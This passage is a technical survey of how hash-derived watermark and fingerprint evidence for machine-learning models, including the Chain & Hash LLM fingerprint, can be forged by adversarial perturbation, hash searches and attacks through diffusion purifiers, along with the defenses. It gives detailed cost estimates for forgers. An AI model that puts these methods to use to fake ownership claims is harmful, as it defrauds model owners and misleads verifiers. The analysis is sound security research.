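If a forger relies on tiny changes, a verifier might prefer a label rule that ignores them. DAWN has such a rule, though Szyller and colleagues designed it to protect a paid prediction service from customers who use its answers to train a copy of the model. The service deliberately answers under 0.5 percent of queries wrongly. A copy trained on the service's answers learns these errors too, and the owner can later use them as a trigger set.

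Half of the 256 bits in a keyed hash determine whether the service will answer a query wrongly. The other half control a shuffle of the model's class probabilities, which produces the wrong answer. If the hash were computed from the raw pixels, a customer could send several slightly different versions of each image and discard any image whose answers varied. Szyller and colleagues therefore pass the image through a mapping before hashing it, which is meant to give the same result for all the versions.

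Szyller and colleagues' mapping takes features (for example, 100 numbers) from a middle layer of the protected model. It replaces each number with a 1 or a 0 depending on whether the number is above that feature's median on the training data. The keyed hash then takes these bits instead of the pixels. In a test on MNIST, they made ten perturbed versions of each of 10,000 images. For the 121 images that the service would have answered wrongly, perturbations of up to 0.1 left both the model's prediction and the mapping's output unchanged in more than 85 percent of cases. They left the mapping out of their other experiments, so there is little evidence of how well it works on larger models or color photographs.

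If the label stays the same when the image is altered, the forger is back at Level 0. Liu and colleagues describe how the forger computes the label for the original image, runs a targeted attack toward it, and then checks that the mapping has not changed. Using the mapping in DAWN's published code, they found that more than 88 percent of their adversarial images kept the same mapping, and the forger can discard the others. At that rate, producing 40 usable images would take about 46 attacks, or 9,100 passes, without any bit-flipping.

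A change to the image can alter the model's final answer without pushing any feature in the middle of the network across its median. This may be why that 88 percent is so high, even though the mapping comes from the same model that the attack fools.

Szyller and colleagues also mention a simpler mapping, which sorts color values into bins so that small changes disappear. A forger could get around this by adjusting the projection step of PGD. If each bin covers 16 brightness steps, the attack can change a value freely within its bin, and the projection moves any value that leaves the bin back into it, which would guarantee that the label stays the same.

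Tolerance makes forging without gradients harder. Flipping a lowest-order bit usually no longer changes the label, so someone collecting a model's natural mistakes can again keep only about one in ten. The forger also has to use a targeted attack again. Neither obstacle is serious for a forger who has the model's weights.

### When the hash itself has a gradient

Perceptual hashes tolerate more alteration. Unlike cryptographic hashes, they are meant to give similar results for images that look alike, and some use a neural network to measure the likeness. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* by Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) examines one of these, NeuralHash, which Apple developed to recognize known images of child sexual abuse on users' devices.

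NeuralHash runs an image through a network that produces 128 numbers, then multiplies these by a fixed matrix to get 96 numbers. The sign of each one gives one bit of the hash. Every step before taking the signs has a gradient, so Struppek and colleagues could adjust the pixels to reach a chosen hash. They defined a loss that grows as any of the 96 numbers moves further onto the wrong side of zero, then changed the pixels to lower it, as a targeted attack lowers the loss on a target label.

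They tried this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each one, they chose the closest match among the hashes of 20,580 dog pictures as the target, which is easier to reach than a random target. The attack matched all 96 bits in 90.81 percent of cases and took 1,190 steps on average. Changing at least one bit of the hash was much easier: it worked on every photograph and took 5.4 steps on average.

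A forger would need much less than a full 96-bit match. If the verifier took the label from the remainder of a perceptual hash, one hash in ten would give the right class, and the forger could usually find one by changing a few bits. The forger could also add the hash loss to the loss for the model's output and lower both at once, which is impossible with SHA-256.

The verifier could instead feed the perceptual hash into a cryptographic one, as DAWN does with its mapping. The forger could then no longer steer toward a particular label, but could still get a new random one by changing a single perceptual bit. If each change took 5.4 steps, ten would take 54 steps per image, about half as many as the 100-step attack on the model. Or the forger could keep the perceptual bits unchanged and target the attack at the label they already give.

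## Does making every label depend on every image stop the forger?

Per-image hashing fails because a forger can finish one image, leave it alone and move on to the next. Joint hashing takes that option away. At Level 2 of Kallas and Furon's scale, the claimant feeds all *s* images and the secret key into the hash together, and every label comes from the combined result:

$$(y_1,\dots,y_s)=H(x_1,\dots,x_s;\,\text{key}).$$

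One hash can supply labels for many images, because each of its digits in base *c* can serve as the label of one image. Forty labels from ten classes need about 133 bits, and SHA-256 produces 256 bits.

If the verifier requires every label to be wrong for its image, an honest owner can no longer fix one label by flipping a bit, because the flip redraws the other labels too. But about one draw in 68 makes all 40 labels wrong, so the owner can redraw until that happens.

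The forger begins as before, by running a gradient attack on each image or collecting the model's own mistakes. Either way, the model gives a fixed list of 40 outputs. Flipping one bit in an image leaves those outputs unchanged but redraws all 40 labels, and on average four of the new labels match the outputs. Suppose a very lucky draw gives 30 matches and the verifier requires 33. Under per-image hashing, the forger would keep the 30 matches and work on the other ten images. When every label depends on every image, changing any of those ten redraws all 40 labels, and the next draw again gives about four matches.

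Each draw passes with probability $2^{-R}$, where *R* is the rarity the verifier demands, so the forger needs $2^R$ draws on average. Kallas and Furon put the total cost at

$$W_2 = s\,(2tF + 2^R H).$$

The only difference from per-image hashing is that $2^R$ has replaced *c*.

Better gradient attacks can't reduce the $2^R$. If the hash behaves like a source of random numbers, its labels have no relation to its input images, so every new set of images has the same chance of passing, however cleverly the forger made it. Changing the key or reordering the same images gives the forger another draw at the same odds.

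### The threshold sets the cost

With 40 images and ten classes, the chance of 33 or more matches is

$$\sum_{j=33}^{40}\binom{40}{j}\,0.1^{j}\,0.9^{40-j}\approx 9.1\times10^{-27},$$

which is 86.5 bits. (Kallas and Furon's table gives 86 bits for this case. Their text gives 97, which would be right for 35 matches.) The forger needs about $1.1\times10^{26}$ draws, or 3.5 million years at a trillion draws a second.

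Kallas and Furon's formula counts 40 image hashes per draw, which would bring the forger's time to 140 million years. The forger can avoid most of that work because SHA-256 reads its input in order, 64 bytes at a time. A forger who changes only the end of the last image can reuse the intermediate result for everything before it. The table therefore counts draws rather than image hashes.

| Matches required out of 40 | Rarity | Average draws needed | At a million draws a second | At a trillion draws a second |
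|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20.7 bits | 1.7 million | 2 seconds | 2 microseconds |
| 20 | 32.3 bits | 5.3 billion | 89 minutes | 5 milliseconds |
| 25 | 50.0 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years | 19 minutes |
| 30 | 71.5 bits | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 100 million years | 100 years |
| 33 | 86.5 bits | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 trillion years | 3.5 million years |

The *R* in the formula is the score the verifier requires, regardless of the owner's score. Kallas and Furon's marked CIFAR-10 model scored 110 bits, but in their pruning test they accept a claim at 20 bits. A forger could reach 20 bits in seconds, even with joint hashing.

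Raising the threshold is much more effective here than at Level 0, where the forger needs only 200 more model passes for each additional match. Under joint hashing, going from 16 to 17 required matches multiplies the expected number of draws by about 6, and going from 33 to 34 multiplies it by 44.

### Hashing only the images so far

A designer might try to get the same protection with a running hash, in which each label depends on its own image and all the images before it:

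$$y_i = H(x_1,\dots,x_i;\,\text{key}) \bmod c.$$

The last label now depends on all the images, and changing the first image redraws every label. The forger can get around this by working in order. The first label depends only on the first image, so the forger flips bits there until the label matches, which takes *c* hashes on average, and never touches that image again. The second label depends on the first image, which is now fixed, and on the second, so another *c* hashes settle it. This continues to the end of the list, and the total is

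$$W = s\,(2tF + cH).$$

This takes the same work as Level 1, except that the inputs to the hash are slightly longer. To get 40 matches out of 40 with ten classes, the forger needs about 400 hashes, while full joint hashing would require 10⁴⁰ draws.

The forger's tries add up rather than multiply if the forger can settle some labels permanently while other images can still change. The number of tries needed depends on how many labels remain open when the forger chooses the last image.

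Suppose 40 images are linked in a ring, so that each label depends on its own image and the next one, and the last label depends on the last image and the first. The forger can start at the last image and work backward, settling one label at a time. Only the first image, chosen last, has to satisfy two labels at once, which takes about 100 tries with ten classes. The whole ring takes about 480 tries.

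### Triggers that are themselves hashes

The 2020 protocol of Zhu and colleagues prevents perturbation differently, by not letting the claimant choose most of the trigger images. The claimant picks a starting image and a key, and a program makes each further trigger by hashing the previous one. It cuts the image into blocks of 32 values, appends the key to each block, and runs SHA-256 on the result. Each 256-bit hash supplies 32 new eight-bit values, so the output is another image of the same size, which looks like random noise.

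A second hash computes each label from one whole trigger, so each label depends directly on only that trigger, as in per-image hashing. But each trigger after the first depends on the previous one and the key, so the starting image and the key determine the entire set. The claimant submits only these two, and the verifier recomputes the rest.

A forger could still run a gradient attack on the fifth trigger and make the model output "frog". But the altered image would have to be the hash of some fourth trigger, and finding that trigger would mean inverting SHA-256. The forger can directly perturb only the starting image, and changing it changes every later trigger and redraws all the labels. With the running hash above, the forger could adjust a new image at every position.

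Because the triggers are generated block by block, changing one value in the starting image alters only the corresponding block in each later trigger, out of 96 blocks in a CIFAR-10 image. The model may well give many of the same outputs as before. This doesn't help the forger, because the label hash covers the whole image, so the change still redraws every label.

The forger can then only guess, and Zhu and colleagues set their threshold to guard against that. They assumed that each trigger had a 99 percent chance of surviving changes to the model, and looked for the smallest trigger set that would let an honest owner pass at least 99 percent of the time while a forged set passed with probability at most 10⁻³². This gave the 36 matches out of 38 already mentioned for ten classes, and 18 out of 20 for 100 classes. The ten-class threshold gives 110 bits of protection against guessing, which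 is very strong.

The forger can reduce the work slightly by extending one chain and testing each run of 38 consecutive images, since any trigger could itself have been a starting image. Each new attempt then takes one more model pass instead of 38, which saves about five bits out of 110. The rule makes forgery hard but leaves the owner little room for error, since a thief can defeat the claim by making the model forget three triggers.

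### When the required output is a whole image

A class label carries little information, so Zhu and colleagues need dozens of triggers. *Black-Box Watermark Method Based on Vision Reasoning* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of hash to models that output images. The method, WaViR, takes an ordinary picture, splits each color channel into blocks of 32 pixels, and replaces each block with the SHA-256 hash of the block and a secret key. The owner trains the model to turn the original picture into this hash-made image. At verification, the model's output and the hash-made image must score at least 0.9 on SSIM, a standard similarity measure that compares brightness, contrast and structure and gives 1 for identical images.

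They tested it on MPRNet, which removes rain from photographs, and CycleGAN, which turns photographs into paintings and back:

| Model | Similarity with the genuine trigger | Similarity with the forged trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MPRNet | 0.998 | 0.004 |
| CycleGAN | 0.959 | 0.111 |

The forger in this test worked backward from a chosen output to an input that produced it, then hashed that input. The search didn't take the hash into account, so, as expected, the hash looked nothing like the model's output. None of 100 ordinary test images passed either, which suggests that accidental matches are unlikely but doesn't show whether a forger could find a match by searching for one.

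Such a search might be possible because, in WaViR, each block of the required output depends only on the matching block of the input and the key. A forger could look for one block that resembles its own hash, then repeat it across the picture, so that the hash-made image resembles the input. A rain-removal model returns a picture without rain almost unchanged, so its output might resemble the hash-made image too.

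If the values behave randomly, about one block in 800 billion has a correlation of 0.9 or more with its own hash, and about one in 20 quadrillion reaches 0.95. At a trillion hashes a second, finding a block that reaches 0.95 would take about five hours. This is a rough calculation, and the attack may fail in practice because the repeated block would form vertical stripes, which the model might treat as rain. Hashing the whole picture to make each block would prevent this attack anyway, because no block could then be fixed independently of the others.

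### ChainMarks and the choice of a signature

ChainMarks also builds its triggers as a hash chain. The owner chooses a random seed key, hashes it to make one noise image, hashes that image to make the next, and so on. To label the triggers, the program writes the owner's digital signature in base *c* and assigns one digit to each trigger, so the images and labels don't depend on each other.

Choi and colleagues tested this against a gradient attack that adds adjustable noise to trigger images until the model gives the desired labels. The attack succeeded against four older schemes on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It failed against ChainMarks because the altered images no longer formed a hash chain, which is also why perturbation fails against Zhu and colleagues' protocol.

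Choi and colleagues also say that trying one seed after another is computationally infeasible for a forger because it takes an exponential number of trials. Whether it is infeasible depends on the threshold, and theirs is low. In their experiments, a random seed passes with probability 0.01, so a forger needs about 100 seeds. At the strictest threshold they recommend, the probability is one in a million, so a forger needs about a million seeds. Extending a single chain and reusing the outputs would take fewer than a million model passes per trigger position. At the ImageNet speeds given earlier, a million passes would take about two hours.

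The threshold calculation has a more serious problem if the claimant can choose the signature. Choi and colleagues fed ten million random noise images to an unmarked CIFAR-10 model, which put up to 99.62 percent of them in a single class. Suppose that class is "bird". The model then labels almost every trigger "bird", whatever the seed, so the number of matches is roughly the number of "bird" digits in the signature.

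For a signature of 100 digits, Choi and colleagues calculate that 14 matches would happen by chance with probability 2.45 × 10⁻¹², so they consider 14 sufficient. But their formula fixes the average number of matches at 100/10 = 10, which is reasonable if the signature contains ten "bird" digits. If it contains 14, the model will match all 14 for about 95 percent of seeds.

Signatures with 14 or more "bird" digits are common. If the digits are random, the number of "bird" digits follows the same binomial distribution as the number of matches under the 1/*c* rule, which gives a chance of 12.4 percent. The table compares the two calculations at three settings.

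| Highest chance the verifier allows | Matches required out of 100 | Chance of a false claim, by Choi and colleagues' estimate | Random signatures with at least that many "bird" digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12 | 0.15% | 30% |
| 1 in a million | 13 | 0.00004% | 20% |
| 1 in 10 million | 14 | 0.0000000002% | 12% |

A forger who can choose among signatures would therefore need to try about eight to find one that passes at 14 matches, plus a few queries to learn which class the model predicts most often. The forger would not need a gradient attack or a long search for a seed. Some people would also pass without trying, because their signature happened to match enough of the model's predictions.

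Choi and colleagues did not test this calculation. Whether a forger could get enough draws depends on how the verifier fixes the signature, which Choi and colleagues leave fairly open. Their example of a signature is a hash of the owner's name, and they assume that an attacker uses labels from the attacker's own signature. They give no rule for which form of a name counts or when a claimant must register it. If "Smith Vision Ltd" and "Smith Vision Limited" are both acceptable, the claimant already has two draws, and registering a few more companies would supply the rest. A signature made with a cryptographic key has the same weakness if the claimant can create new keys freely.

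The verifier can repair the threshold in two ways. One is to calculate the expected number of matches from the actual signature, as Choi and colleagues' general formula does before they replace that number with the average. The other is to require many more matches. If the threshold is 50 out of 100, a random signature passes with a probability of about 2^-77, however biased the model is. Owners could probably meet this threshold, since the marked models matched all 100 triggers at first and still averaged 67 percent on CIFAR-10 after attacks.

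Choi and colleagues also suggest revealing only the first 20 triggers and accepting 14 matches among them, so that the owner can keep the rest secret for later disputes. This test is far stricter than requiring 14 matches out of 100, since a random signature has only about a 1 in 2^32 chance of passing. But a forger who can hash a million possible names a second would still find one that passes in a little over an hour.

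### Two matches out of ten

*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) applies true joint hashing to language models, with a very low threshold. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short responses, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". A program hashes each question together with the full set of ten and the response list, and the last byte of the hash gives the required response's position in the list. The owner then trains the model to give those responses. Changing any one question changes the required response to all of them.

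Russinovich and colleagues calculate that a forger has at most a (1/256)ᵏ chance of guessing all *k* responses, which is 80 bits for ten questions. But their verifier accepts a claim with only two matches out of ten. They estimate that an unmarked model gives a given required response less than one time in a thousand. On that basis, a false claim succeeds with probability 4.48 × 10⁻⁵, which is only 14 bits, so a forger would need about 22,000 attempts on average.

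A forger can do better by choosing questions that the model already answers with phrases on the list. Each answer then has a 1 in 256 chance of being the required one, and two or more of the ten match about once in 1,500 draws. If the order of the questions affects the hash, the forger can get each new draw by rearranging the same ten questions and answers. The forgery would then take ten queries and a fraction of a second of hashing.

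The forger can easily find suitable questions, because the claimant also supplies the response list. The forger can ask the model any ten questions and put its answers on the list. But the hash also covers the list, so moving an answer to a better position afterward redraws all ten required responses.

Russinovich and colleagues settle competing claims by asking who can show a fingerprint on the earliest public version of the model. That rule assumes that fingerprints can't be forged without training, so it doesn't help if a forger can build evidence for the earliest version too.

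### What the hash has to cover

Joint hashing stops the forger from fitting images to labels one at a time, as long as the hash covers everything the claimant can choose. The forger can adjust anything left out after seeing the labels. For an image classifier, the hash must cover the key and all the images in their submitted order. For Chain & Hash, it must also cover the response list, which it already does.

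The hash should also include the claimant's identity. *RoSe-Mix* (El Hajjar, Lansari and colleagues, 2025) identifies the trigger set as the main weakness of Kallas and Furon's scheme, because the owner has to show a possibly dishonest verifier the same set that marked the model. Someone who has seen the images and the key could present them as their own. If the hash included the owner's registered name, the same images would get different labels under any other name, and the copied proof would fail.

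Joint hashing is safer than ChainMarks' approach, which takes the labels from the identity alone. Under joint hashing, a claimant who changes names gets another random draw, with the same $2^{-R}$ chance as flipping a bit. The name should still be fixed before the dispute, because otherwise a thief could take the owner's name or a confusingly similar one. If the labels come only from a signature, as in ChainMarks, the signature must be fixed in advance unless the threshold is high enough to withstand a search through many signatures.

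The verifier can set the threshold by deciding how much computing a forger might have. A forger making a trillion draws a second for seven months would make about 2⁶⁴ draws. To keep that forger's chance of success below one in a million, the verifier has to add 20 bits, for a total of 84. With 40 images and ten classes, 32 matches give 81 bits and 33 give 86.5, so the threshold should be 33. Kallas and Furon's marked CIFAR-10 model had 37 matches, so it could lose four and still support its owner's claim.

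## How well does forged evidence pass, and does cleaning the images expose it?

Bao and colleagues (2024, revised January 2025) ran the most direct experiment on forging hash-based evidence. Their protocol needs no advance record of the owner's trigger set. The owner asks a verifier for a function that turns images into labels, fine-tunes the model on the resulting pairs, and releases it. In a dispute, the verifier asks both parties for evidence and decides between them.

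"Forging Model Watermark Evidence with Adversarial Perturbations" tests forged evidence on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. The genuine trigger set contained 1,000 training photographs, 100 from each class, and the model was trained to give them their assigned labels. The forged set contained 1,000 test photographs, also 100 per class, each altered by targeted PGD with a budget of 8/255 under L-infinity or 0.5 under L2. The model gave the assigned label for 99 percent of the genuine images and 99 to 100 percent of the forged ones, so a verifier who only counted matches could not have told the owner from the forger.

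This agrees with Carlini and Wagner's results for attacks with many small steps. Bao and colleagues tested only PGD, not FGSM or AutoAttack.

### The missing hash search

The experiment tests only the image perturbation, not the hash search that the forgery also requires. Bao and colleagues assumed that the attacker had "sufficient time and resources" to break all 1,000 images, and that the hash was a random oracle, an idealized function that returns fresh random labels for every new input. They report no hash search, so they don't say how many hashes or hours one would take. Their 99 to 100 percent is therefore the success rate of targeted PGD on an ordinary classifier.

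How hard the search would be depends on what the hash covers, which they describe in two ways. In one place, they describe a function that maps a single image to a class label. In another, the hash maps "a set of image samples" to one long binary sequence, which the verifier cuts into labels.

Under per-image hashing, a forger needs about 10,000 hashes for 1,000 images, which takes well under a second. Under joint hashing, getting 990 matches would take about 2<sup>3,200</sup> draws, and even a lenient threshold of 250 matches would take about 2<sup>138</sup>, so nobody could produce the forged sets that passed in this experiment.

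### Classifying a cleaned copy

Bao and colleagues' defense is purification. The verifier computes the labels from the submitted images, as before, but gives the model a cleaned copy of each one. If *P* is the purifier and *f* the classifier, image $x_i$ counts as a match when

$$f(P(x_i)) = y_i,$$

where $y_i$ still comes from the hash of the submitted images. Hashing the cleaned copies instead would not work with a purifier that uses random noise, because each run would produce a slightly different image and therefore new labels.

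They used DiffPure, a purifier built on a diffusion model, which is a neural network that has learned to turn noisy images into clean ones. DiffPure adds random noise to the image to drown out the forger's carefully aligned changes, then removes the noise in many small steps. Lee and Kim (2023) explain in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the picture's content.

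The table gives the share of images that matched their assigned labels. The last column is for a model with extra training, explained below.

| Evidence | Images given to the model | Standard model | Model trained on filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | As submitted | 99% | 99% |
| Genuine | Purified | 59% | 83% |
| Forged, L-infinity | As submitted | 100% | 100% |
| Forged, L-infinity | Purified | 12% | 12% |
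| Forged, L2 | As submitted | 100% | 99% |
| Forged, L2 | Purified | 7% | 7% |

After purification, the forgeries matched their target labels roughly 10 percent of the time, about as often as random labels would. Some of the perturbations probably survived, because a perfect purifier should leave far fewer matches if the forger's targets were all wrong for their pictures. The model would usually label a cleaned ship "ship", whatever the target was. The standard model mislabeled 13 percent of purified ordinary photographs, and about a ninth of those mistakes would match the target by chance, which is 1.4 percent of all images.

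Purification also weakened the owner's genuine evidence by 40 points, while lowering the standard model's accuracy on ordinary test photographs only from 94 to 87 percent. This is probably because the model learned "ship" from thousands of pictures but memorized each odd label from a single photograph, so a slightly distorted copy may no longer trigger that label.

### Training the owner's model for purification

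To make the odd labels last, Bao and colleagues train the model on images that have lost some of their fine detail. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, in which slow waves carry the broad shapes and fast ones carry edges and texture. A low-pass filter converts the image into these waves with a Fourier transform, deletes those above a chosen frequency, and converts the rest back. The cutoff is a radius *R*: a wave with horizontal frequency *u* and vertical frequency *v* stays in the image only if

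$$u^2+v^2\le R^2.$$

A smaller radius removes more detail. In a 32 × 32 image, a radius of 8 keeps about a fifth of the 1,024 frequencies. (Their account of the experiment mentions a high-pass filter, but this formula keeps the low frequencies.)

The radius varies during training. The program draws it from a bell curve centered on an upper limit, and draws again if the result is above that limit or below a lower one. The lower limit falls as training goes on, so the model sees mild filtering at first and stronger filtering later. If $Q_R$ is the filter, training minimizes the average loss

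$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathcal{L}\big(f(Q_R(x)),\,y\big)$$

over the training set *D*. The model never sees an image that DiffPure has processed, so the owner doesn't need to know which purifier the verifier will use.

This training raised the match rate of purified genuine evidence from 59 to 83 percent. It also raised accuracy on purified test photographs from 87 to 90 percent, while accuracy on unpurified ones stayed at 94 percent. It didn't help the forger, so it has little downside for an owner who expects purification. But the result comes from one dataset and one purifier, and a purifier that distorts images differently might undo more of the benefit.

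### From 1,000 images to 40

With 1,000 images, even the standard model's evidence is easy to tell from a forgery. A match rate *p* measured on *s* images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{s}},$$

which is 1.6 percentage points for the genuine 59 percent and 1.0 for the forged 12 percent. The gap of 47 points is about 25 times the combined error.

Most trigger sets are much smaller. With 40 images, the standard errors grow to 7.8 and 5.1 points, and the standard model's owner would expect 23.6 matches and the forger 4.8. If the results for each image are independent, a threshold of 16 matches would still separate them well, with the owner passing 99.5 percent of the time and the forger about once in 150,000 attempts.

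However, a threshold of 16 is far too low for joint hashing, which needs about 33 matches out of 40. After purification, the standard model would reach 33 about once in 700 disputes, and the model trained on filtered images would reach it only 63 percent of the time. The owner can solve this by using more triggers. With 200 trigger images, a threshold of 77 matches gives about the same protection as 33 out of 40, and even the standard model should get about 118 matches.

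### Wrong labels that survive purification

The forged evidence in this experiment failed because purification removed the label the forger had chosen in advance. Under per-image hashing, the forger can instead purify an altered image, see which wrong label the model gives, and flip bits in the submitted image until its hash matches that label. A one-bit change is tiny compared with the noise DiffPure adds, so it should have almost no effect on the purified result.

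Bao and colleagues also ran untargeted PGD on test photographs, and their results suggest how many wrong labels such a forger would find. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their error rates.

| Photographs | Mislabeled after purification, standard model | Mislabeled after purification, filter-trained model | Photographs needed for 40 triggers, standard model | Photographs needed for 40 triggers, filter-trained model |
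|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 13% | 10% | 308 | 400 |
| Untargeted L2 attack | 30% | 27% | 133 | 148 |
| Untargeted L-infinity attack | 51% | 46% | 78 | 87 |

The attacks in the last two rows did not account for the purifier, yet the L-infinity attack left about half of the photographs mislabeled after cleaning. The unaltered photographs contain no adversarial perturbation for a purifier to remove. The model mislabels them through ordinary error, and purification causes some of those errors.

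DiffPure adds random noise, so the verifier's run may give a different label from the forger's. To get around this, the forger can purify each image ten or twenty times and keep those that get the same wrong label almost every time. Bao and colleagues did not measure how many images would qualify. But the forger doesn't need every label to repeat, because the honest owner's match rate on the standard model is only 59 percent. More noise might correct more of the wrong labels, though it would probably also reduce the owner's matches.

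### Attacking through the purifier

Bao and colleagues' forger attacked the classifier alone and met the purifier only at verification. A better-prepared forger would treat purifier and classifier as one long network and compute the gradient through both. Because the purifier is random, the forger averages the loss over several runs, a technique called expectation over transformation. With $\omega_j$ for the noise in run *j*, the targeted PGD step becomes

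$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\left(x^{(k)}-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}J\big(P(x^{(k)};\omega_j),t\big)\right)\right).$$

The rest of the attack is the same as before. It now favors changes that still work after cleaning.

Memory was the main obstacle to backpropagating through DiffPure, because intermediate results have to be stored from every denoising step, and there may be a hundred or more. DiffPure's original evaluation avoided this by using a numerical solver to approximate the gradient, which made the attack look weak. Lee and Kim replaced the long denoising process with a shorter one that removes the same amount of noise, and backpropagated through that directly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 74.38 to 46.84 percent. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83 percent using the full gradient. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes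 another way to save memory, which is to backpropagate through one segment of the process at a time.

DiffPure did better under the L2 budget of 0.5, where Lee and Kim still measured 79.45 percent. All these figures are for untargeted attacks, so the success rate for a fixed label would be lower.

Later attacks were more effective. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue that a gradient attack on the combined system mainly steers the diffusion model, so that the purifier itself produces the misleading image. One of their attacks makes broad, smooth changes instead of fine-grained ones, and limits how different the picture looks rather than how much each pixel changes. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced a DiffPure variant's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0 percent. *TARO*'s own purifier was much more robust, though its developers ran that test themselves.

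Smooth changes may also be a problem for an owner who trained with the low-pass filter, because that training teaches the model to rely on the low frequencies, which this attack alters.

### Does it help to keep the purifier secret?

A verifier could keep their choice of purifier secret so that the forger can't compute gradients through it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this situation in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. Two of them, Hanrui Wang and Isao Echizen, also worked on Bao and colleagues' study.

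"Forging Model Watermark Evidence with Adversarial Perturbations" ran PGD through one public diffusion purifier, then tested the resulting images on eight others that the attack had not used. The public purifier needed only three denoising steps, and each of the 40 PGD steps averaged over five random runs. The table shows how often the classifier gave the chosen target label for 500 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

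| Purifier in front of the classifier | PGD on the classifier alone | PGD through the public purifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.0% |
| JPEG compression | 2.2% | 84.2% |
| DiffPure | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| MimicDiffusion | 1.6% | 73.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.8% | 62.0% |
| SSNI | 1.2% | 96.6% |

No images attacked with ordinary PGD kept their target label after DiffPure, which is consistent with Bao and colleagues' low rates for forged evidence. When the attack was run through a different purifier, 66 percent kept it. With an untargeted attack and a budget of 8/255, which is usual for CIFAR-10, the classifier still mislabeled 97.8 percent of the images after DiffPure.

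The experiment favored the attacker in some respects. The attacker had the classifier's weights, and the public purifier added the same amount of noise as DiffPure. The photographs were also larger and more detailed than CIFAR-10 images, so the rates may not carry over. But nearly three quarters of the attacks also got past MimicDiffusion, which used quite different settings. The forger does need to craft the images against a strong purifier. When Wang and colleagues used simple blurring filters instead, fewer than 8 percent of their untargeted images got past DiffPure at 4/255, compared with 63.6 percent when they used the diffusion purifier.

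If a forger matched the 66 percent on Bao and colleagues' task, the forged set would score between the standard owner's 59 percent and the 83 percent of the owner who trained with the filter. But the forger can test images on several public purifiers and submit only those that keep the target label. At a 66 percent success rate, 40 successes take about 61 attacks. Each attack took 2.3 minutes, so the set would be ready in a little over two hours.

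The computing time needed for an attack has varied widely between studies. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a successful attack on a diffusion purifier that began with 64 images and used two A100 graphics processors for two days, or about 1.5 processor-hours per image. After 100 steps, the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1 percent. Even at that rate, 40 images would take only 60 processor-hours, which is not much in a dispute over a valuable model.

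### Random noise and repeated claims

The verifier's random noise may matter more than the secrecy of the purifier. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who knew the random values in advance, and concluded that these purifiers resist attack mainly through randomness and have little ability to remove perturbations. The verifier should therefore draw the noise only after the claimant has submitted the images, because a forger could prepare for the exact run if the noise came from a published seed.

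Randomness also means the same evidence can fail one test and pass the next. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) warn in *DiffHammer* that testing each image once underestimates the risk if an attacker may submit it again. *DiffBreak* makes the same criticism of earlier evaluations.

Suppose a verifier requires 30 matches out of 40, and each forged image matches 66 percent of the time. The forger averages about 26 matches and passes 15 percent of the time. If the verifier allows ten submissions with fresh noise each time, the chance that at least one passes is 80 percent. A verifier can prevent this by accepting one submission per dispute, or by purifying each image many times and using the average match rate. Averaging doesn't help against images that the forger selected because they survive most runs.

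### Hardening the accused model

Adversarial training protects the model itself, so it doesn't depend on what the verifier does. Liu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against triggers that a claimant forged without access to the accused model, relying on transferability. They trained the accused model on PGD examples with a budget of 16/255 for 20 passes through the data. The share of forged triggers that matched fell from 94.3 to 32.5 percent, and the model's accuracy on ordinary images fell from 86.3 to 83.1 percent.

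A match rate of 32.5 percent may still be enough for a forger's false claim to succeed. For Adi and colleagues' scheme, it would pass Liu and colleagues' preferred threshold of 29.0 percent, which is the average over independent and stolen models, but not their strictest threshold of 48.0 percent. The forged triggers in this test were untargeted. Fixing the labels in advance would probably lower the match rate, and access to the model's weights would presumably raise it.

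Unlike purification, hardening the model does not weaken an honest owner's trigger-set evidence at verification. But the developer has to do it before release, and it makes the model slightly less accurate for every user, even if no dispute ever arises.

### Forged patterns for dataset watermarks

A related forgery targets watermarks in published datasets. The owner of a dataset stamps a pattern, such as a small cross, on some of the images and relabels the stamped images as one class. A model trained on the data learns to predict that class whenever the pattern appears. The owner can test a suspect model by comparing its predictions on new images with and without the pattern.

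*Forging the Unforgeable* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied how an accused model developer might respond. To cast doubt on what the owner's test proves, the developer produces a different pattern with the same effect as the owner's mark, rather than claiming that mark. The developer first finds the stamped images in the public dataset by looking for unusual high-frequency detail, which identified them with 90.2 to 100 percent accuracy, and then trains a clean model on the remaining images.

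A small neural network called a variational autoencoder turns random noise into candidate patterns. It is trained using gradients from both the accused model and a clean model. One part of the loss favors patterns that the accused model responds to as it does to the owner's, and the other favors patterns that let the clean model keep giving correct labels. After 500 training steps, the network produces one pattern that the forger can stamp on any image.

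Li and colleagues tested forged patterns on six kinds of dataset watermark, using CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The forged patterns produced the owner's chosen class on 86.9 to 100 percent of images, compared with 81.0 to 100 percent for the original patterns. When the accused model returned probabilities, both kinds of pattern had highly significant effects in the statistical test. Neither kind had a significant effect on clean models.

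This is weaker evidence about hash-derived labels than it may seem, because the forger makes one pattern for all images rather than a separate perturbation for each, and never has to match a hash. The attack also relies on a response that the accused model learned from the owner's data. When Li and colleagues left out the part of the loss that uses the accused model, the forged patterns worked on at most 2 percent of images.

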